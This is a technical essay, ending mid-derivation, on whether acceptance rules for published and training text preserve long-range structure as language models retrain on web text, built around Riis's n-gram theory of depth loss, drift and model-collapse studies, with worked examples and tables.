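# Descriptive and Normative Curation of Public Text: Can Acceptance Criteria Keep a Learner's Depth?

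## What does it mean for text or a learner to be deep?

Developers train large language models mainly to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it, and the public web is their largest source of training text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have written a growing part of the web. When a model drafts an article or a product page, editors, search rankings, moderators and automated tests determine whether the draft reaches the public. Programs called crawlers then copy web pages in bulk, and developers train the next model on the copies.

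Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimated that about 24 percent of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. A Pew Research Center study of the same archive, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Pew's restriction to English does not explain its lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Pew counted the pages that a single detector flagged, while the larger study combined two detectors and corrected for their errors, but it is unclear how much of the difference this explains. Older,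 human-written pages also lower both figures. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, Pew's share rises above a third, according to Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*.

One worry about the loop is that text may lose its long-range structure. A detective story might mention a limp in chapter two that matters in chapter thirty, and the last line of a proof might rest on an assumption from the first page. Text can lose such links and stay fluent, because fluency depends mostly on neighbouring words. The question is whether the rules people and programs use to accept text, for publication or for training, can protect these links as the loop repeats.

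In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) develops a mathematical theory of the loop and uses it to answer that question exactly. Riis distinguishes descriptive rules, which measure text against the current statistics of the corpus (the text from which a learner learns), from normative rules, which apply a standard, not necessarily a moral one, such as correctness, quality or novelty. The corpus loses its long-range structure under descriptive rules but can keep some of it under normative rules.

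Riis proves this for n-gram models, which predict the next word by looking up what followed the last few words in their training text. They are decades old and far weaker than transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, but every probability in them can be written down. Riis compares their role to that of tabular Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that stores a separate value for each action in each situation. Hardly anyone would run a large system that way, but theorists can prove things about it. The paper "does not claim that transformers literally obey variable-order n-gram dynamics". It connects n-gram models to transformers through the corpus, because any learner that trains on next-word prediction moves toward the probabilities in its corpus, as far as its architecture and training allow.

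### Tokens, counts and rollouts

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word or part of a word. Real systems mostly use parts of words, so they can build unfamiliar words from familiar pieces, but the examples here use whole words or single digits. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. "The water" is a 2-gram, or bigram, and "the water of" is a 3-gram, or trigram. An order-n model predicts the next token from the previous n−1 tokens, so an order-2 model uses one previous token and an order-3 model uses two.

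Fitting such a model means counting. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook on language processing, uses a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do", so the order-2 model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I". "am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence, so each continuation has a probability of 1/2. Two of the three sentences start with "I", so the probability of starting a sentence with "I" is 2/3.

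The model uses these numbers to generate text by drawing a first word, then each next word given the previous one, until it draws the end of a sentence. The rollout is the resulting distribution of text. It gives "I am Sam" a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/9, although the sentence makes up a third of the corpus. The missing probability has gone to sentences that nobody wrote, such as "I am", with probability 2/9, and "Sam" on its own, with probability 1/6. Every step in these sentences occurs in the corpus. An order-2 model cannot represent the fact that the steps never occur in that combination, because it no longer has access to the first word when it chooses the third.

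Longer windows improve generated text. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples from models trained on Shakespeare's works, the order-2 model produces "What means, sir. I confess she?", which is nonsense even though each pair of neighbouring words is passable. The order-3 sentences begin to sound like Shakespeare.

### Entropy and divergence in bits

Bits can measure how much a rollout misses. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is by the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that the best possible code needs to report it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, someone tells a bookmaker which of eight horses to bet on. If all eight are equally likely, the message takes 3 bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four, the best code uses shorter messages for the favourites and averages 2 bits.

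Now suppose the sender has the wrong distribution in mind. The bets follow the uneven probabilities, but the code treats all horses alike and spends 3 bits each time. The average cost under the wrong distribution is the cross-entropy, here 3 bits. Subtracting the entropy, 2 bits, leaves 1 bit of waste per race. That waste is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution P from the assumed distribution Q:

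D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. The divergence is infinite if some outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q.

The same unit works for prose. Jurafsky and Martin fitted models to 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy per word, was 962 for order 1, 170 for order 2 and 109 for order 3, or roughly 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word. Knowing the previous word saves about 2.5 bits, and knowing the one before it saves a further 0.6. The second saving would probably be larger with more training text, since 38 million words are few for estimating trigrams. Even so, newspaper English has structure that an order-2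 model misses.

### The test for shallow text

Riis calls a distribution over token sequences n-shallow when the next token depends only on the n−1 tokens before it. An order-n model can capture such a distribution completely, because earlier tokens don't improve the prediction once those n−1 are known.

To check this, choose a block length r greater than n and record how often each block of r tokens occurs. Reduce these frequencies to the frequencies of n-grams, discarding everything longer. Fit an order-n model to the n-grams, let it generate blocks of r tokens, and compare them with the original blocks. If P stands for the frequencies in the corpus, the regenerated block x₁…xᵣ has probability

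Q(x₁…xᵣ) = P(x₁…xₙ) × P(xₙ₊₁ | x₂…xₙ) × … × P(xᵣ | xᵣ₋ₙ₊₁…xᵣ₋₁)

where each factor after the first is the probability of one more token given the n−1 before it. The text passes if Q equals P for every block length. If it fails at some length, D(P‖Q) gives the size of the failure, and this is the depth gap, in bits per block of r tokens. It always comes out finite, because any block that occurs in the corpus consists of n-grams that occur there too, so the model can generate it.

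Because the divergence splits up token by token, the depth gap can also be read as a sum over the tokens after the first n in the block. Each token contributes the amount that the tokens outside the model's window would add to a prediction that already uses the tokens inside it.

Riis also calls a text n-deep when it is not (n−1)-shallow, so a text that no order-2 model generates is 3-deep. The paper's appendix departs from this definition when it calls a text 3-deep because no order-3 model generates it. By the definition, that text is 4-deep. Using the depth gap, with n and r stated, avoids the confusion.

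### A repeating text with a gap of one bit

The text 001100110011… repeats the four digits 0011 without end. Its trigrams cycle through 001, 011, 110 and 100, so each of these has probability 1/4 and the other four possible trigrams never occur. The bigrams 00, 01, 11 and 10 also each have probability 1/4.

In the text, 0s and 1s are each followed by a 0 half the time and by a 1 half the time. An order-2 model fitted to the text therefore gives each digit a probability of 1/2 whatever the previous digit was, so it behaves like a fair coin. All eight trigrams are equally likely in its rollout.

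| Trigram | Probability in the text | Probability in the order-2 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 001 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 010 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 011 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 100 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 101 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 110 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 0 | 1/8 |

Four trigrams contribute to the divergence, each with probability 1/4 in the text and 1/8 in the rollout, so the depth gap is 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 2, or 1 bit per block of three tokens. Riis searched numerically through the possible trigram distributions of two-symbol texts that are stationary, meaning their statistics stay the same from start to finish, and found none with a larger gap for an order-2 model.

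The depth gap grows with block length. The text still contains only four different four-digit blocks. Each has probability 1/4 in the text and 1/16 under the coin, so the gap is 2 bits. At ten digits the gap is 8 bits, one for every digit after the second. A depth gap therefore means little without the block length.

With order 3 the gap disappears. The next digit is always 1 after 00 or 01 and always 0 after 11 or 10. The order-3 model regenerates the text exactly, so the text is 3-shallow. It is also 3-deep, because it is not 2-shallow.

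Depth in this sense differs from both complexity and randomness. The text 010101… is as regular as 0011 repeated, but its gap is zero because an order-2 model reproduces it without error. Real coin flips are as random as a two-symbol text can be, and their gap is also zero because no amount of context helps predict them. The text that repeats 001 has a gap between these and that of 0011. An order-2 model correctly predicts the digit after a 1 but has to guess after a 0, and the gap for three tokens is 2/3 of a bit.

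Riis applies shallowness to distributions and not to individual texts, because any finite text in which no run of n−1 tokens repeats would trivially pass the test for n-shallowness. Shakespeare's works, for example, contain 884,647 words by Jurafsky and Martin's count, while his vocabulary allows 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences. Jurafsky and Martin's order-4 model generated "It cannot be but so", which appears word for word in *King John*; only six continuations follow "It cannot be" in the corpus. At higher orders nearly every context occurs once and has one continuation, so the model reproduces the text. The 0011 text avoids the problem because it is infinite and its frequencies are exact.

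This limits the test's use outside the theory. Riis puts the vocabularies of modern language models at about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even with 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible trigrams, and nobody can estimate the frequencies of blocks hundreds of tokens long by counting them. Researchers therefore have to measure the depth of real corpora indirectly. The theory also assumes that the distribution of blocks stays the same throughout a corpus, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that natural language is not stationary, because the probability of a word can depend on events at any distance.

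### The depth of a learner

Everything so far concerns the corpus. A learner's depth is how far back a trained model makes real use of context. The 0011 text is an example where the corpus's depth and the learner's depth differ.

To an order-2 learner, this text is indistinguishable from a series of coin flips, so its loss stays at 1 bit per token however long it trains. A trained order-3 learner can predict every token after the first two digits. The text has the same depth in both cases.

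A learner's window can also be longer than its text requires. An order-10 learner has nine tokens of context, but on the text 010101… only the last of them matters, and on coin flips none do. A long window is therefore not evidence that a learner is deep. According to Riis, a learner trained on an n-shallow corpus gains nothing from looking back more than n−1 tokens, while a learner trained on a deeper one "can, in principle, exploit the full depth". The corpus limits how deep a learner can be, and a learner may fall short of that limit because its window is too short, it has too little data or it is poorly trained. Riis also notes that when one generation of learners replaces another, learners with longer windows than their predecessors can maintain all the statistics the predecessors left in the corpus, but learners with shorter windows in general cannot.

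Measurements of a learner's depth can go wrong by stopping too early, as the 0011 text shows. An order-1 model, which ignores context, also gives each digit a probability of 1/2. Moving from order 1 to order 2 therefore doesn't improve the prediction, but moving to order 3 removes all the uncertainty. Someone who lengthened the window one token at a time and stopped at the first step without a gain would wrongly conclude that the text was random.

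In the loop, evidence about the depth of the text does not settle the depth of the learner, or vice versa. An acceptance rule might keep a corpus deep while the models trained on it still use only nearby context. If a new model uses distant context poorly, the cause may be its corpus or its training, and an experiment has to hold one of these fixed to tell which.

### Syntactic nesting

Linguists use "depth" in another sense, to mean the number of clauses nested inside one another. "The rat died" has no embedded clause, "the rat the cat bit died" has one, and "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died" has two, which is too many for most readers to follow.

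The two ideas overlap. If 0 stands for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one, the repeating text becomes (())(())(()), with one pair of brackets nested inside another. The same text could also describe a lamp that is off for two seconds and on for two, in which case nothing is nested. The depth gap is 1 bit in both cases because it depends only on which tokens follow which. A fixed pattern of nesting also doesn't need a very long window. An order-3 model reproduces (()) repeated, and an order-4 model reproduces ((())) repeated.

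By contrast, a collection of balanced bracket strings with no limit on nesting is not n-shallow for any n. A closing bracket may come next only if an earlier bracket is still open, and that bracket may lie arbitrarily far back, so no finite window always shows whether there is one. Dependencies like this motivated Noam Chomsky's case against n-gram models in the 1950s. As Jurafsky and Martin recount, he granted that finite-state Markov processes, which include n-gram models, might be useful in engineering, but argued that they could not be a complete model of what people know about grammar. Riis does not use them that way. In the theory, long-range structure means any statistical dependences that reach past the window, including many that are not syntactic, such as the limp in chapter two.

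## What happens when models retrain on unfiltered text?

The simplest version of the loop has no acceptance rule, so model output replaces some of the corpus regardless of quality. The text still changes because each round draws a finite sample, which leaves some content out by chance. This random change is called drift, and it favours no content over any other. Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher modelled it mathematically for genes in the early 1930s, and Riis applies their model to words.

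### One round of the loop

Riis starts with a human-written corpus of M tokens and fits an n-gram model to it. Each generation keeps a random share 1−α of the corpus and replaces the rest with αM tokens generated by the model. A new model is then fitted to the resulting corpus, which still has M tokens. At α = 1 the whole corpus is replaced each generation, while at α = 0.25 three quarters of it carries over. From the second round on, the text carried over already includes model output, so the loop keeps no separate reserve of human writing.

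The exact results are for an order-1 model, which draws every word at its current frequency. Suppose α = 1 and a word has frequency p. One draw misses the word with probability 1−p, so M independent draws all miss it with probability

(1−p)^M

Suppose each model trains on M tokens drawn independently from the previous model. A word with probability p is missing from the new corpus with probability (1 − p)^M. If M is 100,000, this chance is practically zero for a word that makes up 1 percent of the text. For a word that occurred once in the previous corpus, p is 1/M, and the chance is about 1/e, or 37 percent. The loss is permanent, because the model gives no probability to words it has not seen.

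Keeping part of the corpus lowers the risk of losing a rare word in any one round. A word that occurs once disappears only if its position is in the replaced share and none of the αM new draws produces it. The first condition has probability α and the second about e^−α, so the chance of losing the word is about 30 percent at α = 0.5 and 19 percent at α = 0.25.

These risks add up over the generations. Repeating the calculation for 12 rounds of full replacement gives a word that starts with one occurrence an 86 percent chance of disappearing, compared with 23 percent for a word that starts with ten.

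### Why rare words die out

The retraining loop doesn't change a word's expected frequency, even if the word is rare. If a word fills n of the M positions, then on average the kept text contains (1−α)n occurrences and the new text adds αn, for a total of n.

The actual frequency does change, for two reasons. Chance determines which positions the loop keeps, and this gives the number of kept occurrences a variance of about α(1−α)n(1−μ), where μ = n/M is the word's frequency. The new draws add αn(1−μ). Adding the two and dividing by M² gives the variance of the next frequency:

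α(2−α) μ(1−μ) / M

This is the formula in Riis's appendix. The formula in the main text is α²μ(1−μ)/M, because there the kept share preserves the current frequencies exactly and the new batch always has M tokens, weighted by α. The two formulas agree at α = 1, but at α = 0.25 the variance in the appendix is seven times as large.

A word can die out even though its average count stays constant. At a count of 0 no model can generate the word again, and at a count of M every draw produces it. The count fluctuates until it reaches one of these two values. If a word starts with k positions, its average count is still k at the end, when the count is either 0 or M. The probability of ending at M is therefore k/M, and the probability of dying out is 1−k/M. A word with 40 occurrences in 100,000 tokens has a 99.96 percent chance of eventual extinction and a 0.04 percent chance of becoming the only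 word left.

The share α affects only the speed of drift, not this result. At α = 0.25, the variance per round is 44 percent of its value under full replacement, so the same amount of drift takes about 2.3 times as many rounds.

Rare words start disappearing in the first round of retraining, but total collapse, to a corpus of one repeated word, is too remote to matter. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution. They calculate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before anyone noticed.

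### Doyle, Austen and Darwin

Riis also ran the loop with trigram models on the works of three authors. Arthur Conan Doyle's corpus has about 4 million tokens and 55,000 distinct words, Jane Austen's has 601,000 tokens and 14,000 distinct words, and Charles Darwin's has 356,000 tokens and 15,600 distinct words. After 12 generations, Riis counted how many of the original distinct words and trigrams still occurred.

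| Corpus | Words left, α = 0.25 | Words left, α = 0.5 | Words left, α = 1 | Trigrams left, α = 0.25 | Trigrams left, α = 0.5 | Trigrams left, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 86.0% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 71.7% | 68.3% | 21.1% |
| Austen | 84.7% | 81.9% | 44.9% | 66.1% | 62.3% | 16.9% |
| Darwin | 82.5% | 80.8% | 40.8% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 16.5% |

Under full replacement, 41 to 47 percent of the vocabulary survived, but only 17 to 21 percent of the trigrams did. Losing about half the vocabulary fits the theory, since many of the words in any literary vocabulary occur only once or twice.

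The runs with partial replacement fit the appendix's model less well. Under that model, a word that occurs once has an 83 percent chance of disappearing within 12 rounds at α = 0.5 and an 86 percent chance at α = 1. But the Doyle corpus lost only 16 percent of its words at α = 0.5, compared with 53 percent at α = 1. The kept share must have protected rare words better in these runs than random selection would, so they are not a clean test of the formula.

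Trigrams disappear faster than words because a trigram is at most as frequent as the rarest word in it, and usually much rarer. If a word occurs 20 times, each time in a different phrase, the chance that a full replacement misses the word is about two in a billion. Each phrase has an expected count of one, so its chance of disappearing is about 37 percent. The word will almost certainly survive the round but lose several of its phrases.

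Riis's models can continue when a phrase is missing from the corpus because they back off. If the last two words never occur together in the corpus, the model drops the older one and predicts from the other alone. For example, if no text contains "Sherlock Holmes" any more, the model continues with whatever tends to follow "Holmes". A trigram model then works like an order-2 model, although its window has not changed. The output stays fluent, but many phrases share the shorter context, so the continuation is more likely to be a common one. The next model then learns from this more generic text.

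Drift can also remove things that nobody would miss. In a pilot run, Riis added unusual spellings to the Austen corpus at a rate of 0.5 percent. The loop reduced these spellings and raised the share of standard forms, but it also lost rare genuine words. Riis therefore describes the result as concentration, not simply deterioration.

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already compared words to gene variants for language models in general. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) gives bounds on the number of distinct symbols left after a given number of rounds of training. The proof covers only models without context, but the bounds also held closely for higher-order n-gram models of Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

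### Drift in structure

Counts of surviving trigrams do not directly measure depth. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2010) instead tracks how structure changes along chains of learners. Each learner reads a string of symbols, infers the smallest state machine that reproduces the string's statistics, and generates a new string for the next learner. A state machine is a set of internal states with probabilities for moving between them, and it needs more than one state only if past symbols affect what comes next. These machines can gain or lose states from one generation to the next, unlike an n-gram model, which has a fixed window.

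One chain started with random strings of 0s and 1s that never had two 0s in a row. Generating them takes two states, because the machine has to keep track of whether it has just produced a 0. The probability of producing a 0 after a 1 then drifted. In some runs it rose to 1, and the text became fixed as 010101…, which still needs both states. In others it fell until 0s were so rare that the learner merged the two states. The learner then modeled the text as flips of a biased coin, whose bias usually drifted until only 1s were left. A return to the two-state machine was highly improbable.

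Structure can therefore disappear in one step after changing gradually for a long time. The original text is 2-deep by Riis's definition, and coin flips are not. The chains with memory stopped changing much sooner than chains that started as coin flips, because memory increased the variance between generations.

But drift can reduce a text's variety without making it shallow. For example, an order-3 model reproduces the repeating text 0011 exactly, so resampling never changes the text and it keeps its depth.

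Crutchfield and Whalen stress that none of this happens with infinite samples. Their learners can add as many states as the text requires. Riis's learners have fixed windows and can lose depth even with unlimited text.

### Model collapse in neural networks

Most of the public discussion goes back to Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model loses rare events, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The main cause they give is finite sampling, which in their simplest case leads to the same end as Riis's word model. Two other causes would operate even with unlimited data. A model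 may be unable to represent the distribution, or its training procedure may fail to find the best fit.

For their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikitext-2. They had it continue each 64-token block of the original text with 64 more tokens, then trained the next generation on the continuations. Performance on real text declined, though only slightly when each generation also got a random 10 percent of the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the 2023 version of this experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model. They argue that this is not collapse under several common definitions. The experiment also doesn't isolate drift, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to probability.

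*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) separates drift from other losses by comparing chains of models with a Wright–Fisher prediction that has no adjustable parameters. In a trigram chain, sampling accounted for the loss of rare words. OPT-125m, a small neural network, lost more rare words than drift predicts at the first copy and fewer afterwards, so sampling theory alone does not describe its losses.

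### Liu's test of grammatical features

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) asked which features of language disappear when neural models retrain on their own output. The study used five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens from 32 fixed prompts, and Liu fine-tuned it on those texts without adding human writing. The experiment covered eleven generations, including the original model.

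Liu tracked 17 features, grouped into four classes by how many nested grammatical dependencies each feature requires. Surface markers such as "however", "perhaps" and dashes require none. Local syntax, such as regular past tenses, requires one, and clause structures such as questions, passives and relative clauses require two. The deepest class contains only the subjunctive. The table shows each class's average change by the last generation for the four models with published class averages. It also shows the rank correlation between a feature's depth and its rate of decline.

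| Model | Surface markers | Local syntax | Clause structure | Subjunctive | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | +24.9% | −10.0% | −47.2% | −52.7% | 0.373 |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% | 0.609 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% | 0.498 |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% | 0.705 |

The fifth model, OPT-1.3B, had a correlation of 0.563. The pooled correlation for all five models was 0.540. A feature's initial frequency predicted its decline much less well, at 0.225. As a control, Liu fine-tuned GPT-2 on fresh human text in every round and found a correlation of 0.039.

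That control should be compared with GPT-2's own 0.373, because Liu ran it only on GPT-2. With 17 features, 0.373 is not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and three shorter reruns with different random seeds gave only 0.09 to 0.18. The collapse of deep syntax is clearest in GPT-2. In the Pythia models, clause structures mostly held steady or grew, and much of the correlation comes from surface markers becoming more frequent. The +131 percent for Pythia-1.4B is mainly due to a sharp increase in parentheses; without them it is +12 percent. All five models are small by current standards.

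Some measures moved in the opposite direction. GPT-2's parse trees became 45 percent deeper, and the number of subordinate clauses per sentence rose by a third. Liu attributes this to long chains of clauses in place of real nesting, but the clause count includes relative and adverbial clauses, which are nested. Longer sentences may explain part of the rise.

Drift alone cannot have produced the changes in GPT-2. Passives occurred about 5.6 times per thousand tokens in its samples, or roughly 4,000 times in a generation's output. Random sampling would shift a count of that size by 1 or 2 percent per round and by about 5 percent over ten rounds, but passives fell by 56 percent. One possible systematic cause is the sampling method, which cut off unlikely words and penalised repetition. When Liu removed these restrictions for five generations, surface markers and local syntax each fell by about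 11 percent and clause structures by 26.5 percent. Surface markers no longer grew, but the deeper features still declined faster.

Liu's scale also does not measure depth in Riis's sense. A passive such as "was opened" counts as deep because of its grammar, although its two words are adjacent and a trigram model can learn the pair. The scale does not count a reference to something three pages back at all. The experiment is evidence that unfiltered retraining changes grammar unevenly, but it does not show how far back the surviving dependencies reach.

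### New and old human text

Schaeffer and colleagues call full replacement highly unrealistic because people keep writing, and old pages do not vanish when a company trains a model.

New human text makes losses reversible. If a tenth of every corpus is new human writing, a word that people use about once per corpus has a 10 percent chance of appearing in that tenth, so if it disappears, it returns after about ten rounds on average. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* compares the effect to migration, which brings lost gene variants back into a population.

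In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old training text with keeping it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. Test error grew from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. Larger training sets do not explain the difference, because models trained on purely synthetic sets of the same growing size still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so the result is about keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it.

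They also proved the contrast for linear regression. With T data points per round, d input variables and noise variance σ², the test error after n rounds is

replacing: σ²d/(T−d−1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T−d−1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the last factor is 10 in the first case and 1.55 in the second. In the second case it can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error.

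The same sum applies to Riis's single-word model if the corpus accumulates. All later batches together add at most π²/6 − 1, or about 0.64, times the variance that a single full replacement would add. A word from the original text also cannot disappear from the corpus, although its frequency may fall. By contrast, Riis's kept share comes from the current corpus, so it loses original text in every round.

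The risk of collapse depends on how far back the training data go. In simulations for *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training on the output of the last few models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. With data from all past models, only one run in 100 collapsed within 500 generations.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the theory to a broad class of models whose parameters are chosen to make the training data most probable. If data accumulate, the models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, and the sample per round needs to grow only very slowly with the number of rounds. The proof requires that small changes in the parameters have only small effects, and that the same outcomes remain possible whatever the parameters. Standard neural networks meet the second condition because they give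 every token some probability, but Riis's n-gram models do not because they give unseen words none. Barzilai and Shamir also constructed artificial models that break the first condition. These can be excellent after the first round of training and far off after the second, even when the training set still contains all the original data.

Accumulation averages out random errors but does not correct a systematic bias like the one in Liu's experiment. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) analyses linear models trained on a mixture of real data and synthetic data labelled by a wrong rule. Beyond some point, more data no longer reduces their error unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) likewise concludes that avoiding collapse requires more human data than earlier work implied.

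The source of synthetic data matters as well as the amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. A model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable, but it collapses if unstable models feed into it, directly or through other models.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect average error to rise catastrophically for the web as a whole. They do expect models to lose some of the tails of the distribution, but say it is unclear how much and how fast. Average error is a poor measure of this loss because a rare phrase or a link across many pages contributes little to it. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error. The generated faces still varied in major features such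 as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

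## Why does mirroring the corpus lose depth?

Even in an unlimited corpus, where no phrase disappears by chance, depth can disappear. Riis traces this loss to how agents choose what to publish. Agents are the people and models that read the corpus and add to it. They follow a descriptive rule if they apply no standard beyond the statistics of the corpus. They may repost passages from it, generate new text from a model fitted to it, or deliberate at length, for example by drafting several continuations before choosing one. But they do not check whether the result is correct, good or new. Riis writes that such an agent "accepts the statistical status quo and publishes accordingly". A program that rewrites product pages to read like other product pages follows a descriptive rule. If it also checks each page against the manufacturer's data sheet, it follows a normative rule.

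Riis represents deliberation as looking ahead. An order-n model that looks L tokens ahead works with blocks of r = n + L tokens, but under descriptive publication this does not preserve links longer than the model's own window. By Theorem 2(a), the distributions that reproduce themselves under descriptive publication with unlimited text are exactly the n-shallow ones, which an order-n model regenerates in full. When the corpus is n-shallow, an agent that looks ahead publishes the same text as one that writes one token at a time.

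Much of this follows from the definition of n-shallow text. The theorem also covers only where the process can stop, not how quickly a corpus gets there. But the shape of the set of possible stopping points makes the loss easier to understand.

### Six repeating texts

A text of 0s and 1s has eight possible trigrams. Their frequencies add up to 1, which leaves seven free numbers, but in an endless text they must also meet three more conditions. The trigram 100 marks the start of each run of two or more 0s, and 001 marks its end, so these two trigrams must be equally frequent. The same holds for 011 and 110. Each occurrence of the pair 01 also ends one trigram and begins another, so 001 and 101 together must be as frequent as 010 and 011 together. Four free numbers remain, and the possible trigram distributions fill a four-dimensional body with flat sides.

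Riis calls the distributions in this body self-consistent because an order-3 model reproduces their trigram frequencies. The body has six corners, each corresponding to a repeating text. The table gives each corner's depth gap for an order-2 model and blocks of three tokens.

| Repeating text | Trigrams, all equally frequent | Depth gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 000… | 000 | 0 |
| 111… | 111 | 0 |
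| 0101… | 010, 101 | 0 |
| 001001… | 001, 010, 100 | 2/3 |
| 011011… | 011, 110, 101 | 2/3 |
| 00110011… | 001, 011, 110, 100 | 1 |

Every other point is a mixture of these six. If the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are stops, and each trigram is a one-way route from its first pair to its last, then an endless text is an endless journey. Any such journey breaks up into round trips that visit no stop twice, and there are only six of those. Goldstein, Kuna and colleagues (2015), in *Translation invariant extensions of finite volume measures*, had already proved this link between corners and repeating texts in work on particles arranged along a line. Riis counts 19 corners for order-4 models of two-symbol text and 30,176 for order 6.

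Far less of the body remains when order-2 models regenerate the text. An order-2 model of 0s and 1s has only two parameters, the probability of a 0 after a 0 and the probability of a 0 after a 1. Its rollouts therefore form a two-dimensional surface inside the four-dimensional body, and only the first three corners in the table lie on that surface. The text 001001… does not, because it contains 001 but never 000. An order-2 model can exclude 000 only if its probability of a 0 after a 0 is zero, which also excludes 001.

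The surface is curved, so a mixture of shallow texts need not be shallow. Suppose a quarter of the documents in a corpus contain only 0s, a quarter contain only 1s and half alternate between the two. An order-2 model could reproduce any one of these kinds of document, but the whole corpus has a depth gap of 1 bit, as large as that of the 0011 text. The next digit is always 0 after 00 and always 1 after 10, but an order-2 model uses only the last digit, which doesn't identify the kind of document.

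Real corpora also mix many kinds of document. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) consider this mixing as one possible reason why English becomes more predictable with more context, since a longer excerpt narrows down what sort of text it comes from. Depth in Riis's sense can therefore come from differences between documents as well as from links within them.

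### What regeneration keeps

With unlimited text, an order-n model leaves the n-gram frequencies of the corpus unchanged. It starts each block with an n-gram drawn at its current frequency, then uses the last n−1 tokens as the context for the next token. In an endless text, each context ends n-grams as often as it begins them, so the fitted probabilities also produce the next n-gram at its current frequency, and the same holds for each later n-gram in the block.

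But many different corpora share the same n-gram frequencies. Each of the four bigrams makes up a quarter of the total in the 0011 text, the mixed corpus above and a series of coin flips. Goldstein and colleagues proved that the rollout has the highest entropy of all texts with the same n-gram frequencies. An order-2 model trained on any of these three corpora therefore generates coin flips.

The depth gap equals the entropy that regeneration adds. The rollout's log-probabilities depend only on n-grams, and the corpus and the rollout have the same n-grams, so

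D(P‖Q) = H(Q) − H(P)

where H is the entropy of a block, P the corpus and Q the rollout. For the 0011 text, a block of three tokens has 2 bits of entropy, and three coin flips have 3.

Drift removes variety, but a corpus that loses depth through regeneration gains new combinations, such as the sentences in the "I am Sam" example that nobody wrote. Counting distinct phrases would therefore not detect the damage and might even suggest an improvement.

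### How fast the gap closes

The speed depends on how much text the agents copy. Suppose that in each generation they copy a share λ of the corpus exactly and an order-n model regenerates the rest. If Pₜ is the distribution of blocks after t generations, then

Pₜ₊₁ = λPₜ + (1−λ)Q

The rollout Q is the same in every generation, because it depends only on the n-gram frequencies, and neither copying nor regeneration changes those. Subtracting Q from both sides and repeating the step gives

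Pₜ − Q = λᵗ(P₀ − Q)

Each generation therefore multiplies the corpus's difference from the shallow rollout by λ. The corpus moves in a straight line towards the point on the surface with the same n-gram frequencies.

In the 0011 text, each of the four trigrams that occur starts at a frequency of 1/4 and falls towards 1/8, while the other four rise from 0 towards 1/8. After t generations the frequencies are (1+x)/8 and (1−x)/8, where x = λᵗ, and the depth gap is

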